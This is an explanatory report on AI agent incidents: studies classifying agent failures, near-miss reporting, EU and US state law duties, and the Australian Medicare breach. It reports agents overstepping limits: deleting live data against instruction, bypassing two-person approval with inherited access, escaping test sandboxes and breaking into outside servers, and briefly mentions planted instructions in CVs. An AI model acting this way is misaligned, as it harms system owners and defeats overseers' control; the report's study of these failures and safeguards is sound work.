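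They screened 363 candidate incidents. To qualify, an incident had to involve a system that planned and used tools by itself, and the account had to explain how the failure came about. They excluded robots, self-driving vehicles and benchmark experiments, but included demonstrated attacks on live products. That left 62 incidents, 37 of them from 2025.

AI models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.8 read each account twice, with differently worded prompts, and picked out features of the failure. Fixed rules then turned these features into categories. A version of GPT-5.6 repeated the exercise, and Telukunta settled the disagreements.

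Each incident has one main category, plus a secondary category for every other scale that contributed. If several qualified, the main category was the first in the order below whose controls could have stopped the failure. The last column shows roughly which of the four levels of data, model, execution and organisation those controls belong to.

| Category | When it applies | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|
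| Single agent | A well-designed agent, with proper guardrails and permissions, would have prevented the failure | Model, execution |
| Groups of agents | The failure required agents to interact or share information | Data, execution |
| Human supervision | A person was supposed to oversee the agent but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to act | Execution, organisation |
| Fleet operations | Deployment, monitoring, cost control or rollback was at fault | Execution, organisation |

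These categories group failures by the scale at which they happen, not by which of the four levels the relevant control sits at. The Replit agent ignored an instruction (model) and had permission to delete live data (execution), yet both faults belong to the single-agent category. A missing permission and a missing rollback function fall into different categories, although both are execution-level controls. Training data has no category of its own. The share of incidents that cross categories could therefore be higher or lower than the share that cross levels.

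| Category | Main category | Involved at all |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| Groups of agents | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Human supervision | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Fleet operations | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

Of the 62 incidents, 51 involved more than one category (82%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 90%). The paper also gives 83% in one place, probably from an earlier count. The team removed a self-driving vehicle incident late in the process, and 52 of 63 would round to 83%.

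### How the coding shaped the result

Telukunta and colleagues expected many incidents to have groups of agents or human supervision as their main category, but only 15% did. They acknowledge that their rule pushes incidents towards the single-agent category. For example, if an agent deletes a database after a tired employee approves the command, the single agent becomes the main category because a stricter permission could also have stopped the deletion. If the rule had started from the other end of the list, fleet operations could have been the main category in up to 49 incidents instead of one.

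The 82% doesn't depend on that order, but it does depend on the secondary categories, where the coders agreed least. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 between Claude's two readings and 0.64 between Claude and GPT. Both figures mostly reflect agreement on whether to admit a candidate, since the study rejected about five in six. For the secondary categories, the overlap between Claude and GPT averaged only 0.173, meaning that of all the secondary categories either model gave an incident, both gave about one in six.

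This weakens the figures for human supervision and fleet operations the most. The 82% could still be right if both models usually identified a second category and disagreed only about which one, but an average overlap can't show whether they did.

Hindsight is also a problem. A coder who knows that an agent destroyed data will look for anything that could have saved it, and better monitoring or a working rollback nearly always could have. Since the fleet category includes missing monitoring, almost any failure that ended badly can be placed in it.

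The same paper contains a rough check on this, scoring 35 company deployments that were found through published descriptions and not selected for failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.25 for single-agent controls, 0.23 for human supervision and 0.24 for fleet operations. No deployment showed any control on groups of agents. The paper treats undocumented controls as absent, so the true scores are probably higher. Even so, missing controls seem to be common in systems with no known failure, so discovering a missing control after an accident is weak evidence that its absence contributed. For stronger evidence, coders would need to compare failed systems with similar ones that had not failed, ideally without knowing which were which.

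A single fault can also appear in several categories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally needed for changes to live systems. It then deleted and recreated an environment, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Someone classifying the incident could reasonably record three failures, in permissions, human approval and deployment, but all three resulted from one decision about access. An incident that falls into several categories may therefore have a single cause and need only one repair.

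### Two larger collections

Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public repository. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, such as an agent exceeding its task or an error that nobody notices in time. The two coders agreed well on a shared sample, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of breakdown.

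An incident could involve several kinds, and the 695 incidents have 1,142 codes in total, an average of 1.6 each. If every incident has at least one code, 447 codes remain, so at most 447 incidents (64%) can have more than one. The same calculation gives at most 60% for the 242 incidents in which the AI system took the lead, which are the most similar to those in the smaller study.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures, vulnerabilities and demonstrated attacks. One person assigned or settled the original labels and another checked them. The registry also matches 451 of the records to a standard list of ten security risks for AI agents, partly by automatic rules. Of these, 350 (78%) match more than one risk.

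| Study | Incidents coded | What the codes describe | Share with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Four scales of operation | 82% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 451 | Ten security risks | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Twelve kinds of breakdown | At most 64% |

The 78% doesn't confirm the 82%, because an incident in which a planted instruction makes an agent misuse its email tool can count as both a hijacked goal and a misused tool, even if one gate could have stopped it. The lower figure from Wang and colleagues doesn't refute the 82% either, since two failed controls can produce a single kind of breakdown. All three studies support the modest claim that one label is often not enough to describe an agent failure, but none measures how often failures involve more than one of the four levels: data, model, execution and organisation.

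The makeup of a sample depends heavily on its sources. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones in the two repositories. In the registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and accidents involved actual harm, compared with 5 of the 285 that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

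Companies also find more incidents when they look for them. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that similar incidents at other developers came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

### The reliability-engineering diagnosis

Reliability engineers study how often systems fail in use and whether repairs help. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply their methods to AI and propose four levels of diagnosis:

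- *Technical components*: the model, its data or its software produces something wrong.
- *The operational loop*: the agent skips a check, trusts stale memory or fails to stop.
- *Conduct*: the agent's actions break limits on authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety.
- *Network and governance*: errors spread between agents, or oversight is weak.

They write that a severe incident may span all four levels, citing the summer's hacking tests. An agent found a way onto the internet, went beyond its intended sandbox, affected real systems without permission and exposed weak oversight of the test. These are largely four descriptions of one chain of events. An agent that goes beyond its sandbox will often exceed its authorisation too, so a severe incident is unlikely to involve only one level.

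Pan and colleagues classify a milder case, a Deloitte report to the Australian government that contained invented references, as mainly a component failure. But the firm also published the report without catching the errors, which an outside academic found. An auditor could just as well call the case a governance failure.

Pan and colleagues' scheme works better as a checklist for repairs than as a way to count failures. An investigator who has found a faulty model can use it to also check why the agent didn't stop, why its permissions allowed the action and who was overseeing it. The researchers decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports because the reports don't record how much people used the systems.

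### What a record of harm leaves out

Classifying every harmful incident correctly would still not show how often one failed control leads to harm. Suppose an access filter fails 1,000 times at each of two companies, each failure produces one harmful email, and a mail gate is the only other control. If the gate catches 95% of these emails at the first company and 50% at the second, 50 cause harm at the first and 500 at the second. All the harmful incidents at both companies involve two failed controls, but a filter failure is ten times as likely to cause harm at the second. A record of harmful incidents would not reveal this difference because it leaves out the emails the gate caught, 950 at the first company and 500 at the second.

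Existing records contain little information about controls that worked. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources don't include how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues write that controls that work are seldom reported. According to Wang and colleagues, the two repositories they used don't show whether there was an approval step or how many actions the agent took after a person was last involved.

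A count of failures also doesn't show how many repairs were needed to prevent an accident. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility among AI agents, draws on 42 entries from public records and studies of robot accidents. In every accident with more than one failure, all the failures had to occur together, so preventing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Most of these robots worked in industry, and AI agents may differ. But the finding is a reason not to assume that the 82% of cases that crossed categories needed repairs in several categories.

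### What near-miss records would add

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because a control caught it or by luck. In the example of the mail gate, counting near misses would supply the missing 950 or 500 cases. The company could then calculate the chance that a broken filter leads to harm:

harmful cases ÷ (harmful cases + cases that another control caught).

This gives 5% for the better gate and 50% for the worse one. The record would have to include which control failed and which one caught the problem, and list lucky escapes separately. A near miss that ended only because an attacker lost interest is not evidence that the mail gate works.

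In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance mainly distinguishes control incidents from control near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer expects that a large enough collection of reports could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

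By that definition, the OpenAI agents' takeover of the package service in June would probably have counted as a separate incident, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for instance through a planted instruction. Records based on the guidance would therefore be of little use for judging how well controls withstand attacks.

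Incident reports alone still don't give failure rates. Aviation is the usual model for reporting, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the confidential system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says these voluntary reports cannot show how often events happen. Calculating a rate also requires a record of how much the system is used.

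Counting events per mile instead of in total can change how self-driving car companies compare. California required companies to report each time a test car left automated mode, along with the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 such events at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, with 224, and Zoox had 58. Per 1,000 miles, however, Waymo had 0.08 and Zoox had 0.59, about seven times as many. They also used the mileage to check for improvement, and found that Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month while Waymo's showed no clear change. For AI agents, hours of work or the number of tool calls could replace miles.

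These figures omit cases where a driver isn't watching but nothing happens, because the car stays in automated mode and no event is recorded. Records for AI agents would have the same gap, since a company whose staff approve everything would report few near misses. A low count can mean either a safe system or an inattentive monitor, so the records need some independent check, such as an audit of a random sample of logs.

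Companies also have reasons not to report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and testing legal protection for companies that report early and honestly.

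A company can also create near misses deliberately. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes introducing controlled faults into realistic workflows to see whether the rest of the system detects and contains them. For the office assistant, engineers could switch off the document filter in a test copy, plant 1,000 harmful instructions and count how many emails get past the gate. This would directly measure how often that gap leads to harm, at least for the kinds of attack the engineers thought to try.

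## How law assigns controls to the levels

OpenAI could test agents without monitoring their reasoning, and Anthropic could leave a useful set of tasks out of Mythos 5's training, because these decisions were largely theirs. Law can turn some of these decisions into duties and give outsiders the right to check them. The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties at all four levels for systems it calls high-risk, although most of these duties don't apply yet. American states that regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do so mainly at the organisational level.

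### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of how people use it or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product they cover, such as a medical device or a lift. The office assistant isn't high-risk, but it would normally become so if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

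Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. A company that builds and uses its own recruitment assistant is both provider and deployer.

| Level | Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Provider | Use training and test data that suit the purpose, represent the people concerned and contain as few errors as possible; check them for bias and gaps |
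| Model and execution | 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Execution | 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs of events |
| Execution and organisation | 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| Organisation | 9 | Provider | Find, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life |
| Organisation | 17 | Provider | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and accountability |
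| Organisation | 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep logs for at least six months |
| Organisation | 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 10 is about fairness and accuracy more than dangerous knowledge. It would require the provider of a recruitment assistant to check whether past hiring decisions had taught the assistant to reject women, but not to remove virology from the training data. It covers only the data used to develop the system, not the documents the system reads in use. Hidden instructions in an applicant's CV ("rank this candidate first") come under Article 15, which requires defences against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

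Article 9 sets an order of preference for managing risks. The provider must first remove or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and finally give deployers information and training. Dulac and colleagues recommended much the same approach in their reply to Perrow.

Several duties work only if both the provider and the deployer act. Article 12 requires the provider to build logging into the system, but logs can't prevent harm if nobody reviews them, as happened with Uber's recordings of its test drivers. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

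Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, but they do not include near misses.

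### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, changed the start date for most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Older papers often give the original date.

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
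| The same articles, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73, incident reports | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed by name |

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the others. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. The duty to report incidents therefore formally applies, but it probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them, in Article 6, are among those postponed.

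Under the amendments, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a recruitment assistant in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are in place. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which took longer to write than planned. Member states were also slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance.

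Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. A further ban began on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system made for this purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

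This ban is a better example of a law that already covers several levels. In the preamble, the European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters that act while the model runs, and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Providers can choose their own combination, but it must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the production of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

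### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

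SB 53 lets developers choose their own controls rather than requiring a particular data filter, sandbox or monitor. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

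From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

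The AI Act's high-risk rules deal mainly with products on the market, but a framework under California's SB 53 must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model bypasses human oversight. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks.

### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on medical claims. Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister presented to parliament in November.

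Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, an ordinary task that didn't call for hacking. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

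| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, found in a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |

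The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. By contrast, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days after a monitoring tool flagged it.

No law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach to Australia. SB 53 was the most likely to apply, because OpenAI is based in California and the law covers internal use. But its definition of a critical safety incident covers only deaths or injuries from a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The published accounts of the Medicare breach describe none of these. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

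The AI Act's high-risk rules didn't apply either, because they were not yet in force and would not have covered a research agent that OpenAI had not put on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the definition of a serious incident again requires serious harm or a breach of EU rights law. Australia's data-breach scheme applies to organisations that hold personal information, and the files belonged to Services Australia.

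Even if a reporting duty had covered the breach, it would have removed only part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have required notice to the government by 15 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August. But 54 of the 84 days between the breach and the day Services Australia read the email had passed by the time OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery, and could give a company a reason not to look. A monitor on the agent's run could have raised an alarm in June.

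A report also has to reach somebody who will act on it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found weaknesses in the government's procedures, which were built for malicious hacking and not designed to recognise a new kind of incident.

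### What Australia has proposed

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, which headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) slightly overstate. Ministers have gone further in public, saying they plan to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties.

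Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six duties under consideration. AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
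- adapt to new standards and rules

The first would address the Medicare case most directly, because it would apply while a model is being trained. The review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, for example by limiting how agencies may use what they are told, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly.

Another proposal would create a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that develop AI models. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Ordinary hacking offences generally require a person who intended the act, and OpenAI says the June breach was unintentional. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would have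 broken the proposed laws.

### Where the duties stop

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider that wants to test a recruitment assistant on real applicants, for instance, must submit a plan to the authorities for approval and report serious incidents during the test. These rules assume that the provider intends to test in the real world, so they probably don't cover an agent that escapes from a sandbox and affects real people. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent in the Medicare case as a prototype that got past safeguards during training, so a law that takes effect at release would have applied too late.

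The EU AI Act binds any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as Osborne Clarke's annotated text of the amended law shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company selling a system to a French hospital must therefore comply. But if the company's test agent damages a server in Sydney, the EU market isn't involved. Under Article 73, reports go to the authorities of the EU country where the incident happened, and under SB 53 they go to a Californian office. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model broke into.

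These laws can also fail to cover outside contractors. Irregular built the exercises for Anthropic's hacking tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left an internet connection open. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking this rule. The rule, which exempts most free open-source components, is meant to give the provider the information it needs to comply. It applies to parts of a high-risk system, not to a firm that tests an unreleased model. Such a firm is also unlikely to meet the revenue and computing thresholds in the state laws. Anthropic now sets its own rules for outside evaluators, but another developer might not.

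### Human oversight on paper

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could appear to meet both requirements and still get little protection. Suppose it asks one recruiter to approve 400 of the assistant's rankings in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The recruiter may be trained and have the authority to overrule the assistant, but can hardly read a CV and a job description in that time.

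Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. On this definition, a signature on every decision is not evidence of effective oversight. Someone must have the task of overseeing the system, notice when something is wrong, and be able to change the outcome. They group the conditions for this under three headings:

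- *People* need the right knowledge, skills and motivation.
- *Technology* must show them what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, and warn them of problems.
- *The organisation* must give them time, resources and clear responsibilities.

The recruiter fails the third condition. The Tempe operator could see the road and brake, but she did not stay motivated and nobody was checking her. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

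How much an overseer must do also varies. The simplest task is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Spotting errors in work that looks normal is harder. The hardest task is to overrule the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, so that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. The recruiter must at least spot errors, and a "stop" button is little help if nothing on the screen shows which applicant the assistant has assessed wrongly.

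Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single decisions from oversight of the system over time. A recruiter who sees one ranking at a time may never notice that the assistant rejects older applicants too often, while an analyst with three months of logs could find the pattern in an afternoon. A third group checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. Splitting the work this way makes sense if the analyst can get the system changed.

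The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, so it doesn't establish how many errors a regulator should expect an overseer to catch. Companies can measure how many their overseers do catch. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among approval requests and found that testers blocked only 13.6% of them. A deployer could slip rankings with known errors into the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter corrects. Measuring this would make it much harder to present a rushed recruiter as a safeguard. Article 15 requires the provider to declare how accurate the system is, but the Act has no similar requirement for the accuracy of the people who oversee it.

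### Prescribing controls or publishing promises

Legislators can prescribe technical controls or require companies to publish their own and follow them. The AI Act and SB 53 both fall between these approaches. The Act requires logs and a way to stop the system, but it mostly sets goals such as "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to standards. SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover and lets the company decide what to promise.

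Companies can make their published promises as vague as they like, which is the main weakness of relying on them. The law can penalise a developer for breaking its framework if it makes the more careful promise to monitor every test run and misses one, but probably not if it promised to monitor only "where appropriate". Companies also write their frameworks under commercial pressure. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered warnings about unmonitored tests by saying that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. If the law required every developer to monitor its test runs, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so.

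However, regulators know less than developers about the newest models and work more slowly. The AI Act's main high-risk duties will begin more than three years after the Act entered into force, largely because the standards weren't ready. By contrast, SB 53 took effect about three months after California's governor signed it. A prescribed control can also be the wrong one. If the law had required every test to use filters that block hacking, developers could not have measured how well their models hack. Companies may also put effort into rules that look good in an audit but don't limit what the system can do, which McCann calls theatre.

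The incidents of 2026 are a reason to prescribe a few controls for tests of capable agents: an isolated network that somebody checks before each run, a monitor that can stop the run, and a person with a clear duty to pause it after an alarm. These controls are well understood, and OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted similar measures after their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Researchers still disagree about which training methods make a model's judgement reliable, so a law that prescribed one could hold back a better one. Published frameworks are better suited to training for now, especially if independent auditors can compare them with what the company actually does. Illinois's audits could help here, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework won't correct a weak framework.

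Penalties matter under either approach. SB 53's main duties cover companies with at least $500 million in revenue. For the smallest of these, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of its duties on high-risk systems. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks it is almost impossible to fine such companies enough and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

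Under Australia's proposed offence, a court would decide which steps were reasonable, rather than the law listing controls or companies setting their own standard. Developers would be uncertain what was required until the first cases, and a court that knows how an accident happened may find the missing precaution more obvious than it was. The court would probably consider what other developers were doing at the time, so the frameworks that California makes companies publish could become evidence in an Australian trial.
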